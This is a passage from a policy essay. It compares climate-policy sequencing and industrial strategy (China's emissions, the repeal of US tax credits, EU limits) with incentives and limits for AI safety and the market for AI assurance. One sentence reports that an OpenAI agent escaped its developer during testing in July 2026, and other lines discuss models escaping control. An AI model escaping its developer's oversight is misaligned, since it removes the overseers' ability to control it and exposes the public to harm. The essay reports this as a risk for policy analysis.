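| July–September 2026 | −3.1% | Coal power fell by 3.3% and oil use in transport by 9% |

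*China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026) gives the figure for 2025, and *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the autumn figure was the largest quarterly fall since the Covid lockdowns of 2022. That fall brought emissions for the first nine months to 0.5 per cent below the same period a year earlier.

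China would almost certainly be emitting more without the factories that Beijing subsidised as part of its industrial strategy. In September, 67 per cent of the passenger cars and half of the heavy trucks sold in China were electric. From July to September, solar, wind and nuclear plants generated 110 terawatt-hours more than a year earlier, more than twice the growth in electricity demand.

But two other causes were unrelated to clean energy policy. A long slump in construction has reduced demand for cement and steel. And the war on Iran disrupted oil shipments through the strait of Hormuz, which raised fuel prices and led people to drive their petrol cars less. Myllyvirta attributes about a third of the fall in oil use in the first half of 2026 to growth in the oil displaced by electric vehicles. Some of that growth was also a response to the crisis, because owners of electric vehicles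 drove them much more than before.

Meanwhile China added 30 gigawatts of coal power in the first half of 2026, the most since 2016, and retired less than 3. Another 204 gigawatts were under construction. In 2021 President Xi Jinping promised that China would gradually reduce its coal consumption between 2026 and 2030. In its new five-year plans, the government says only that coal consumption should "enter a plateau", though it also promises to control coal-power generation and suggests that approval for new plants will be harder to get.

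China's experience in early 2026 shows what can happen when a government builds up a clean industry without making the dirty one cut back. China had plenty of new wind and solar capacity, but the grid couldn't use all of it. Coal generators have little reason to reduce output when the sun shines, because their prices are fixed months in advance and they are paid for being available whether or not they can adjust their output. Myllyvirta estimates that coal power would have fallen in the first half of the year if the grid had wasted no more clean power than before and the wind had been normal. In August the government raised the share of wind and solar power that some provinces may waste from 10 to 15 per cent.

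The strategy may still put financial pressure on coal plants through the market. The new coal plants run for fewer hours each year, which Myllyvirta says is eroding their profits. Owners who are losing money might close their plants or ask for larger payments. Beijing has political reasons to agree to either.

### Emissions avoided abroad

The greatest benefit of China's industrial policy may be lower emissions in other countries, which China's own emissions figures don't count. Those countries emit less because they buy Chinese solar panels, batteries, wind turbines and electric cars. *China’s clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2 as Brazil* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates the effect of one year's exports, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives the main numbers in a summary, *全球瞭望丨英媒：中国出口清洁能源技术助力全球减排* (2026). The products exported in 2026 should avoid about 450 million tonnes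 of carbon dioxide a year, nearly 2 per cent of all emissions outside China. Over their working lives they should avoid 8.4 billion tonnes, compared with 6.8 billion for the exports of 2025.

Making these products also causes emissions, but much smaller ones. CREA's *China’s clean-energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2 by 1%* estimates that the 2024 exports save 220 million tonnes a year and that manufacturing them emitted 110 million tonnes in total. The products therefore offset their manufacturing emissions in about six months.

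These savings are large for one year's trade, and each year's exports add to them. They are still small compared with China's own emissions, which Myllyvirta's figures for the spring imply are about 10.8 billion tonnes a year. The exports of 2026 will offset roughly 4 per cent of that annually.

The estimate combines export volumes with the carbon intensity of electricity in the countries that buy the panels. This works well if a panel in India replaces power from existing plants, but less well if it supplies a factory that would otherwise have had no electricity. Some buyers would also have bought panels from another country if Chinese ones hadn't existed, although they would have paid more and probably bought fewer. And some Chinese exports would have happened without subsidies. The true effect of the industrial policy is therefore probably smaller than 450 million tonnes, but nobody has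 shown by how much.

Even when discounted heavily, China's clean-technology policy is the strongest evidence in the climate record for the competitiveness frame, because it was meant to beat foreign manufacturers and also cut emissions abroad. ChinaTechNews' *How China's clean-tech machine is reshaping the global climate fight* (2026), which carries a Reuters analysis, reports that China sent $132 billion in clean technology and investment to developing countries in 2025. That nearly equals all the climate grants, loans and private finance that wealthy countries sent to poorer ones in 2024 under a 2009 pledge.

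### Separating industrial strategy from limits

To isolate the effect of industrial strategy, researchers would need to compare places that received the same subsidies but faced different emissions limits. China's pilot carbon markets come fairly close. From 2013 a few cities and provinces put a price on industrial emissions, mostly below $10 a tonne, while national industrial policy applied to the whole country. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues find that the pilots cut emissions by about 13 per cent, more than the average for carbon prices elsewhere. If that figure is right, even a weak limit added substantially to what industrial policy was already achieving.

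There are reasons to doubt that China's carbon-pricing pilots reduced emissions. Beijing and Shanghai, two of the pilot areas, are richer than most of China and have their own local subsidies. Factories may also have moved production to provinces without a carbon price, which would make the pilots look successful while national emissions stayed the same. Stechemesser and colleagues found a sharp drop in Chinese industrial emissions in 2016, after the pilots began, but China also cut fossil fuel subsidies that year and had just strengthened its financing for energy efficiency.

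A better study would follow total emissions in matched regions for at least ten years, including the effects of production that moved elsewhere and products sold abroad. It would also compare places with the same emissions limit but different subsidies. Industrial strategy would be enough by itself if subsidised regions without a limit cut their total emissions as much as regions with both, but not if they added clean power and kept their coal plants running. The withdrawal of American clean-energy credits may eventually provide evidence too, since some states have carbon markets and others have none.

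Isolating the effect of the competitiveness frame is harder still. These studies sort policies by instrument, sector or strictness, and none records why a government adopted a policy. A solar subsidy that a minister justified by citing jobs looks the same in the data as one justified by citing floods. Researchers would have to read the speeches and laws, match similar policies that governments had justified differently, and follow them through a recession or an energy crisis. If the competitiveness frame dilutes climate policy, the policies justified by growth should lose their costly parts first.

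China relaxed its coal target as its economy slowed. That would be evidence against framing climate policy as industrial strategy only if governments that gave climate reasons for their policies had kept them under similar pressure, and Sweden, for one, cut its fuel taxes.

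## Whether incentives last and binding limits follow

Supporters of policy sequencing accept that subsidies alone won't cut emissions far enough, but they want governments to begin with incentives to prepare the way for limits. This works only if the incentives last long enough to build clean industries and a government then imposes the limits.

### The case for starting with incentives

Meckling and colleagues used California and the EU as their leading examples when they set out the argument in 2017. The pattern seems to be common. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found that policy sequences leading towards a carbon price appeared consistently.

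The economists Monika Schnitzer and Gernot Wagner made the political case in a 2024 article that Columbia Business School republished. They estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does well over $200 of damage. A tax that high would add almost $2 to a gallon of petrol, which they thought politically impossible in Germany, where people own 40 million petrol and diesel cars. Drivers can accept such a tax more easily once they can afford an electric car, and the cost of solar power and batteries has fallen by more than 99 per cent in 30 years.

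Some of Schnitzer and Wagner's examples fit the theory poorly. LED bulbs took over in the United States after a 2007 law limited household lighting through efficiency standards rather than subsidizing it. President Trump failed to abolish the standards a decade later because LEDs already dominated the market. Schnitzer and Wagner also thought New York had put penalties before incentives with its plan to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan, which the governor had just abandoned. But she revived the plan, and the charge began in January 2025. So a limit can sometimes come first, especially if people get used to it before its opponents gain the power to repeal it.

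### What waiting costs

*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the American energy system to estimate the cost of delaying limits. The model represents each state's energy markets and moves forward in five-year steps. Subsidies stand for incentives, and an economy-wide carbon price stands for limits. The researchers calculated the carbon price each pathway would need in 2050 to produce the same cumulative emissions.

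The dates in the table come from slides Wei Peng presented in March, *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (2026). The $100 is an invented starting point that makes the percentages easier to compare.

| Pathway | Subsidies | Carbon price starts | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits from the start | None | 2025 | $100 |
| Incentives, then an early switch | 2020 to 2030 | 2035 | $111 |
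| Incentives, then a late switch | 2020 to 2040 | 2045 | Up to $140 |
| Interrupted incentives, then a late switch | 2020, then 2030 to 2040 | 2045 | $167 |

The 11 per cent increase applies to a pathway that cuts emissions by 80 per cent by 2050, and it is smaller for easier targets. A decade of incentives is therefore a fairly cheap way to make a carbon price politically possible, if it works. Switching after two decades costs much more and relies heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which hardly anyone yet does on a large scale. Faster innovation would lower the carbon price needed.

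Subsidies work well at first. *What About Emissions?*, Peng's essay on the study, reports that steady subsidies cut energy emissions by 32 per cent between 2015 and 2030, or by 24 per cent if the government suspends them partway through. After 2030 each extra dollar achieves less because the technologies are already cheap, and subsidies alone never bring emissions close to zero by mid-century. Bistline and Clausing reached a similar result for the Inflation Reduction Act before its partial repeal. Expanding its tax credits would have brought modest extra cuts at a higher cost to the government, while adding a modest carbon fee would have brought much larger cuts and lowered that cost.

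The model can't show whether subsidies make limits more likely, because the researchers chose when the carbon price would begin. Peng's slides list political decisions among the things modelers should try to represent in the future.

### Why subsidies leave fossil fuels in place

Luo and colleagues found that oil and gas use stayed high as long as the government relied on subsidies. Peng argues that this happens because subsidies make clean energy cheaper but don't make fossil fuels more expensive or reduce total energy demand.

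Suppose an existing gas plant burns $25 of fuel per megawatt-hour. A new solar farm has to earn $40 per megawatt-hour to repay its builders, and a $12 subsidy lowers that to $28. An electricity company that needs extra power may now choose solar, but it won't build a solar farm to replace the gas plant, because running the old plant is still cheaper. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would change that. The gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the tax would raise its running cost to $45, making the solar farm cheaper even without a subsidy.

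A subsidy of more than $15 would have done the same on sunny days. But the government would have to pay it on every megawatt-hour, and the gas plant would stay open to supply electricity at night.

This causes a political problem for sequencing, because the owners of gas plants and oil wells still have profitable businesses to defend when it is time for a limit. Peng warns that a late limit has to be so severe that it may strengthen their opposition.

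### The credits and their friends

The Inflation Reduction Act tested whether subsidies could create supporters strong enough to protect them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) reports that companies announced $695 billion of clean investment from 2022 to 2024, compared with $288 billion in the previous three years. Congress's tax forecasters first expected the credits to cost about $80 billion over five years, but so many companies claimed them that the forecasters later quadrupled their estimate.

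Many experts thought all this investment would make the act safe. Legal Planet's *Why the Inflation Reduction Act Can't Be Repealed* (2023) called it "virtually untouchable", partly because it contained very few penalties or mandates. Just before the 2024 election, Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks* (2024) argued that spending programmes may be politically more robust than regulations. In February 2025 a consultant quoted in Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* still expected most of the credits to survive because they benefited Republican districts. The Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* (2025) was more cautious, suggesting that the Republicans' tiny House majority might be enough to save the act, "although probably in an amended form".

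In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act without Democratic votes. It ended the credits for electric cars and household solar panels. Wind and solar projects had been eligible until 2033, but they now lose their credits unless they began construction by early July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. Batteries and nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric plants kept their credits into the 2030s, with new restrictions on Chinese involvement.

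The beneficiaries' representatives did little to stop this. The Spokesman-Review reported that Republicans held 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the act's manufacturing credit, and that all 17 voted for the bill. According to Grist, moderate Republicans from high-tax states such as New York traded the credits for a higher cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes, which rose from $10,000 to $40,000. Schnitzer and Wagner had suggested that the 2025 tax negotiations might be the moment to start pricing carbon, but Congress used them to cut the subsidies.

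Driessen (2026) notes in *Were Green Tax Credits Doomed From the Start?* that tax breaks have historically been hard to remove. In the Environmental Law Institute's *Takeaways from the IRA and the OB3*, the tax scholar Daniel Hemel offers several explanations for why green tax credits were different.

- They were expensive, so repealing them freed money for other purposes. The American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* puts the revenue from cutting them at about $499 billion over ten years. Because the cost grew with each new project, the credits became a more tempting target as they succeeded.
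- Many of them paid for durable goods. A family that has already bought an electric car has had its credit and loses nothing when Congress abolishes it.
- Polluting companies took the money without becoming defenders of clean technology. An oil company may build a carbon-capture plant because of a credit, but it still earns most of its income from oil.
- Tax measures can pass the Senate by a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Democrats used it to create the credits, and three years later Republicans used it to cut them.

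Voters didn't reward the politicians responsible either. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* describes three political scientists' 2024 surveys of more than 5,000 Americans. People who lived near a clean-energy project were more likely to know about it, but no more likely to credit President Biden. Overall, 49 per cent gave their governor at least some credit and 41 per cent gave Biden some. Business leaders spoke publicly about nearly every project, but usually thanked state and local officials.

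Party loyalty may explain the vote better than any feature of the credits. A Republican strategist told The Spokesman-Review that defending a Democratic policy against Trump's first big bill was a "nonstarter". Local interests can matter when the pressure is weaker. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* finds that they did in a vote on solar tariffs during Biden's presidency. But a policy that depends on its beneficiaries for protection has to survive votes in which party leaders demand loyalty, and the credits only partly survived this one.

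### Limits that lasted two years

Peng calls the act an "incomplete sequence" because no lasting limits followed the incentives. The Biden administration tried to add limits in 2024, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its emissions standards for vehicles and power plants, including a requirement that heavily used new gas plants capture 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide by 2032. The act's credit for carbon capture made that rule easier to justify, much as Jane Flegal had hoped.

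The new standards fared worse than the credits. Climate Action Tracker's *USA* describes how the Trump administration dismantled them. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 "endangerment finding", the conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for regulating the gases under the Clean Air Act. The EPA then repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. In September it repealed Biden's standards for power plants and proposed removing all remaining older ones.

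This partly supports the claim that incentives last longer than binding limits, since several of the incentives survived. But it also mattered that the EPA had written its rules under existing law, without a new vote in Congress, because the next administration could then remove them without one. A future president who wants to restore them will first have to re-establish that greenhouse gases are dangerous, probably against opposition in court.

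### How much survives

Companies cancelled $57 billion of planned clean investment in 2025, equal to 41 per cent of what they announced that year. In 2023 they cancelled $11 billion, or 5 per cent. The Roosevelt Institute finds that 64 per cent of the investment cancelled since July 2025 had lost some or all of its subsidy. But 49 per cent of the projects announced since then are going ahead without the full credits.

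The institute also collected three projections of American emissions in 2035. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Modelling group | Cut from 2005 under Biden's policies | Cut from 2005 after the 2025 law | Increase in 2035 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton ZERO Lab | 40–44% | 25% | 25–34% |
| Rhodium Group | 41% | 32% | 15% |
| Energy Innovation | 45% | 41% | 7% |

All three groups expect emissions to keep falling, but their estimates of the damage differ by a factor of about four. Bistline, Brown, Cui and several colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Across the studies, the 2022 act was projected to roughly double the emissions cuts expected by 2035 without it, and the 2025 law moves projected emissions back towards that baseline.

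Bermel's *Glass Half Full* (2026) gives the most optimistic assessment, though it covers only the power sector and relies on Energy Innovation's model. It finds that current policies would preserve 74 per cent of the new clean capacity and 67 per cent of the emissions cuts expected from 2025 to 2035 under Biden's policies, including his power-plant rules. Bermel also says that most of the tax credits remain, whereas Climate Action Tracker says the 2025 law rolled most of them back. Which description is right depends largely on whether a credit with new restrictions counts as surviving.

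Bermel's percentages are averages, and the results at the end of the period are worse. Power-sector emissions are 28 per cent higher in 2030 than under Biden's policies and 119 per cent higher in 2035, after which she expects the gap to narrow. She also measures progress from 2021, which includes clean power that companies built before the repeal, and she acknowledges that starting from 2025 would give lower percentages. On the other hand, a shortage of transmission lines would probably have kept Biden's policies from achieving everything the model projects.

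Her results give little support to the political half of sequencing. Most of the clean capacity survives because solar power is cheap and many states require or encourage it, and in her model the remaining federal credits hardly affect how much companies build. Onshore wind, which needs the credits more, keeps only 47 per cent of its expected growth. Solar's price, which had fallen after decades of public support in several countries, protected it even though its beneficiaries in Congress voted against it.

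The study also helps separate the effects of incentives and limits. The credits mostly determined how much clean power companies would build, while the rules determined how quickly they would close coal plants. Under Biden's policies, coal capacity would have fallen from more than 200 gigawatts in 2021 to about 60 in 2030, but without the rules, more than 100 would remain. Bermel concludes that the rules would have produced the deepest emissions cuts.

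She doesn't want to restore the wind and solar credits because she thinks doing so would be expensive and would speed up solar by only about two and a half years. She would rather make permits easier to get and spend public money on newer technologies such as advanced geothermal power. Hart goes further in *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech Silver Lining*, arguing that the 2025 law could do more for clean energy worldwide than the act it replaced. Ending subsidies for a technology once it can compete is reasonable, but sequencing requires a limit to take over at that point, and the United States was removing its limits at the same time.

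### What has happened so far

American greenhouse-gas emissions rose by 2.4 per cent in 2025, faster than the economy. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, find that the new policies, including the repeal, had no meaningful effect that year. A cold winter increased the demand for heating. Natural gas also cost 58 per cent more than in 2024, so power companies burned more coal.

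The year does show the weakness of subsidies without limits. Solar generation grew by 34 per cent, its fastest rate since 2017, but coal generation also grew, by 13 per cent. Generators switched from gas to coal when gas became expensive, and no federal climate policy raised the price of coal. A carbon price would have discouraged the switch, because coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as gas per unit of electricity.

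The repeal should have more effect from the end of the decade. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) expects emissions to fall until 2027 as developers hurry to finish projects that still qualify for credits. By 2040 emissions could be 27 to 41 per cent below their 2005 level. In 2024 the same group had projected a cut of 38 to 56 per cent by 2035. The largest cut it now projects for 2040 is only slightly bigger than the smallest it had projected for 2035. Gaffney and King attribute most of the worsening outlook in the 2025 edition to the new tax law and the repeal of climate rules.

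With the main credits and limits gone, the amount of renewable power American companies add depends largely on fuel prices. They add 53 gigawatts a year in the 2030s if gas is expensive and clean technology is cheap, but only 3 if the reverse is true. Even in the favourable case, a lot of coal power remains, because expensive gas helps coal plants as well as solar farms. In 2040 coal still produces more than 40 per cent of the power sector's emissions.

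### Europe bends its limits

The EU capped emissions when its carbon market opened in 2005, almost two decades before its current industrial strategy. Meckling and colleagues nevertheless count it as a case of incentives first, because countries such as Germany were already subsidising renewable power by then. Both descriptions are fair, because the cap came after those early subsidies but long before the heavy spending to compete with American and Chinese factories.

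Competitiveness arguments have since weakened several European limits. In 2025 the EU let carmakers meet that year's emissions target as an average over three years, after they complained that they faced heavy fines while losing ground to Chinese rivals. In December the European Commission proposed softening the rule that would have ended sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2035. Carmakers would have to cut their new cars' emissions by 90 per cent instead of 100, and make up for the rest with low-carbon European steel and cleaner fuels.

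The same month, European negotiators agreed to cut net emissions by 90 per cent from their 1990 level by 2040, but allowed up to five percentage points of the cut to come from credits bought abroad. Europe's own emissions could therefore be 15 per cent of the 1990 level instead of 10. The deal also delayed a second carbon market, for heating and road fuel, from 2027 to 2028. Fear of higher household bills contributed at least as much to that delay as industrial competition did.

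Some of the simplification weakened the rules very little. The EU exempted about 90 per cent of importers from its charge on the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, which was due to start in January 2026. The exempted importers were so small that the charge still covered about 99 per cent of the emissions.

These changes are dilution in the sense the critics fear, since governments relaxed costly limits to protect industry. But they did not abolish the limits. The EU's main carbon market still covers power stations and heavy industry, and no European authority has withdrawn the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. The order of the policies may have helped. By 2025 companies had spent 20 years planning around a carbon price, and governments were earning tens of billions of euros a year from selling permits. Ending the cap would cost them that income, whereas ending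 the American credits saved Congress money.

European institutions also keep a single election from reversing an EU climate law, because changing one usually takes a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most national governments. An American cap might have been weaker than Europe's even if the Senate had passed one in 2010.

### Incentives for AI developers before limits

AI developers who received a tax credit for safety research would be in much the same position as the American oil companies Hemel describes. They would have little reason to campaign for a limit on the models that earn most of their income.

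Delay is also riskier for AI than for climate policy. Luo and colleagues could make their pathways equivalent because a country that emits too much in the 2030s can partly compensate with deeper cuts in the 2040s, whereas extra care after an AI catastrophe can't make up for it. The ten-year delay that adds only 11 per cent to a carbon price could therefore be far too long for AI, and the credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would have run for ten years.

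Congress could reduce this danger by putting the incentive and the limit in the same law. For example, it could offer a three-year credit and require independent testing of the most capable models from the day the credit ends. A later Congress could still repeal the requirement, but that would take a vote, which the EPA did not need in 2026. Such a law would be harder to pass than a credit alone.

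One of Hemel's explanations applies less to AI, because a credit for safety research would cost a tiny fraction of $499 billion and Congress would gain little by abolishing it. The credit might last for years because nobody bothered to remove it, whether or not a binding limit ever followed.

Hemel also argues that a penalty should be higher if companies think it might be repealed. Economists usually recommend setting a carbon price equal to the damage that a tonne of emissions causes, but a company planning a power station that will run for decades also considers whether the price will last. If the damage is $200 a tonne and the company sees a 50 per cent chance of repeal before it has to pay, it will treat a price of $200 as if it were $100. The price would have to be $400 to have the intended effect.

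The same calculation applies to a fine or a liability rule for AI developers. A company that expects the next administration to cancel a penalty will discount it when deciding how much to spend on safeguards. Doubling the penalty would correct for this in theory, but it would also give the company twice as much reason to lobby for repeal.

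## Whether AI safety resembles clean energy, and whether markets reward it

The lessons of climate policy apply to AI only if safety work resembles clean energy. A basic difference is that solar power can replace coal power, while a safety test accompanies the dangerous AI model instead of replacing it, and usually helps to sell it.

AI safety is more like a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from a coal plant's smoke, than like clean energy. A scrubber costs money to run and produces no extra electricity to sell, so owners mostly install one when a law or a price on sulphur makes it worthwhile. A government could subsidise scrubbers for decades without reducing the number of coal plants.

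### When people use a safer product more

Suppose businesses use an AI system a million times a year, and each use causes $2 of expected harm to other people, for a total of $2 million. The developer pays for AI assurance, fixes the faults it finds, and halves the expected harm to $1 per use. Cautious buyers now trust the system, so use triples to three million a year. Total expected harm rises to $3 million, even though each use is safer.

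If assurance removes a share r of the harm from each use, total harm rises above its original level once use has grown by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − r). With a 50 per cent reduction, use can double before total harm increases, and with a 90 per cent reduction it can grow tenfold. The British government wants use to grow. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presents assurance as a way of "unlocking widespread adoption".

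The example leaves out what the extra uses replace. Suppose people had been doing those two million tasks themselves, and their mistakes caused $1.50 of harm per task. Total harm would then fall from $5 million to $3 million. It can also fall if the new customers had been using a less safe model. In these cases an assured AI system works like a solar panel, so anyone who relies on the comparison needs to say what the safe product displaces.

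Some of the worst risks hardly depend on how often customers use a product. A criminal group needs only one sufficiently capable model, and an AI agent can escape while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Trust affects these risks mainly by increasing sales, which help pay for the next, more capable model.

### Where AI is easier, and where it is harder

AI's clearest advantage over climate change is the small number of actors. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career getting businesses and the public to care about the climate, counts billions of emitters but only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models. Inspectors could visit all of those companies, whereas no climate regulator could inspect every car and boiler.

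This advantage may not last. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, who think controls on developers will become less feasible as more companies build advanced models. They also want society to adapt, so that dangerous models do less damage. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender, and in 1992 Al Gore called excessive faith in it "a kind of laziness". Adaptation suits markets better than prevention. A bank that protects its own computers against AI-assisted hackers keeps most of the benefit, so it will pay for much of that protection without a subsidy.

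AI may also be an easier case than clean energy because safety can improve the product. A kilowatt-hour from a solar farm is identical to one from a coal plant, so clean power had to compete on price. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for two technology policy organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports on interviews with 15 people with experience of AI assurance or related fields. One of them said that audited AI performs better. If that is generally true, buyers have a reason to pay for audits even if they don't care about anyone else's safety.

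The benefits of AI make restraint harder to defend, however. As the climate campaigner puts it, "Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer".

The cost of AI safety is also less certain to fall. Solar panels became cheap as factories made more and more of much the same product. Some safety work could get cheaper too. Anthropic hopes to automate the search for flaws in its models well enough to outdo the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding them. But each new model may need new tests. Anthropic's models now have enough knowledge of biology to pass most of its quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that a model is low-risk. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. AI risk is also harder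 to measure than a solar panel's output because it has no agreed unit.

AI safety probably also has less time than clean energy. An energy researcher writing in Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, describes AI as "climate change on steroids". Both problems are global and possibly irreversible, but the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. Progress was slow even with seat belts, the favourite example of voluntary safety. Groves and colleagues note that Britain did not require drivers to wear them until 1983, 24 years after Volvo introduced its design.

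The same researcher borrows an argument that the economist Martin Weitzman made about climate change in 2014. Weitzman argued that a government should act strongly against even an unlikely catastrophe if the risk has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls so slowly as outcomes get worse that extreme outcomes account for much of the expected damage.

Markets handle the risk of rare catastrophes badly. Suppose ordinary faults in AI products cause $10 billion of damage a year, and a catastrophe costing $20 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $20 billion a year, so halving its probability is worth twice as much as halving the ordinary faults. But customers would notice the drop in faults within months, while in most years they would see no difference from the safeguard against catastrophe.

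Liability would correct only part of this, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. If Anthropic caused the $20 trillion catastrophe, other people would bear more than 90 per cent of the damage even if a court took the whole company.

### The risks that customers will pay to reduce

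A business has good reason to pay for protection against wrong answers, leaks of its clients' data and fines. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or escapes its developer's control, most of the victims will be people who never bought it. Theft of a model harms both the developer, which loses valuable secrets, and the public, which is exposed to whatever the thief does with it. The developer will therefore protect the model, but probably not as well as the public would want.

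DSIT's research on buyers fits this division. It found that most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputations, and might not appreciate how assurance could help with other risks. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders across seven industries, 94 per cent were familiar with performance testing, but only 35 per cent with red-teaming. Many of these leaders use AI without building it, so they have little need to know about red-teaming, but they are also the customers whose purchases are supposed to reward safe developers.

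DSIT concluded that consumers' buying decisions give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter. People in its focus groups judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands and quality marks. The public's worries also differ from those of many safety researchers. In an Anthropic survey cited by the climate campaigner, 64 per cent of people were concerned about job losses, while AI going rogue ranked last at 27 per cent.

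### Whether strict rules make companies stronger

Rules can create demand for safety when customers don't. The Porter hypothesis, which Abiri used in his case for AI regulation, is that rules can also make companies more competitive. The business economist Michael Porter proposed it in 1991 for environmental rules. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer later separated its weak form, that strict rules lead companies to innovate, from its strong form, that the innovation more than repays the cost of compliance.

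The weak form has fairly good support. In 1997 Jaffe and Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but found little evidence that these industries produced more patents. In 2016 Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found that the EU's carbon market had increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent among the companies it covered.

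The evidence for the strong form is weaker. Eli Berman and Linda Bui found in 2001 that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under some of America's strictest air-pollution rules, while refineries elsewhere became less productive, but their study covered only one industry in one region. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson studied factories across the United States and found in 2012 that stricter air-quality rules were associated with a fall of about 2.6 per cent in the productivity of surviving polluting plants. These studies suggest that strict rules usually cost companies something, but much less than industry lobbyists predict.

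There are forecasts for AI but no comparable studies. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* estimated that a central British AI regulator could cost the country £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to existing rules for each sector. That goes against the strong form, but the loss is small, at roughly £300 million a year, or little more than 1 per cent of the £23.9 billion the British AI sector earned in 2024.

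Anthropic's voluntary policy is a small example of the weak form. To meet its own standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, the company developed more accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers. It says the cost was reasonable, which is encouraging, but the strong form would require a profit. Anthropic also wrote the standard itself, so it could choose one it expected to meet.

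### How large the market for assurance is

In 2024 DSIT estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in Britain, employing about 12,600 people and contributing £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms). Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and they contributed £0.36 billion. The largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms. Members of the public told DSIT's researchers that they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

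Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains the forecast that accompanied these figures. The market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of its present obstacles. One obstacle is that assurance has positive externalities. A company that pays for testing also protects other people, so it buys less than would be best for society. This problem, identified here by the government's consultants, is also why critics doubt that markets will produce enough safety.

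In September 2025, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gave a much higher figure of £18.8 billion by 2035, if Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. This is more than the gross value added of the British AI sector in 2024, which the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put at £11.8 billion. The forecast isn't absurd, because the sector had doubled in a year and assurance could grow with it. But in that case sales of assurance would rise mainly because people were using more AI, and would be weak evidence about whether total harm was falling.

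The most ambitious forecast is that the global market for assurance technology could grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) cite it in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. The forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm. DNV, a certification company that has put money into one of Juniper's funds, says the firm invests only in AI assurance. The forecast covers technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy".

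Two research firms have made narrower forecasts. Gartner (2026) covers products that secure AI systems, and Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* covers off-the-shelf software that helps companies govern their use of AI. The table compares all five forecasts. The growth rates for Britain, Gartner and Juniper are calculated from the published figures.

| Forecast | What it covers | Size | Growth per year |
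|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | British assurance, if past growth continues | £6.53 billion in 2035 | 18% |
| DSIT roadmap | British assurance, if barriers to AI adoption fall | £18.8 billion in 2035 | 30% |
| Forrester | AI governance software worldwide | $15.8 billion in 2030 | 30% |
| Gartner | Securing AI worldwide | $7.7 billion in 2028 | 60% |
| Juniper Ventures | Alignment, security, auditing, risk management and authentication worldwide | $276 billion in 2030 | 109% |

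If Gartner's market kept growing by 60 per cent a year, it would reach about $20 billion in 2030. Adding Forrester's figure for governance software gives $36 billion, or 13 per cent of Juniper's $276 billion total. The rest would have to come from products such as alignment tools and auditing services, many of which still need years of research. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculate that Britain could earn almost $24 billion a year if it won the same share of the $276 billion market as it has of cybersecurity, but their estimate is only as reliable as Juniper's total.

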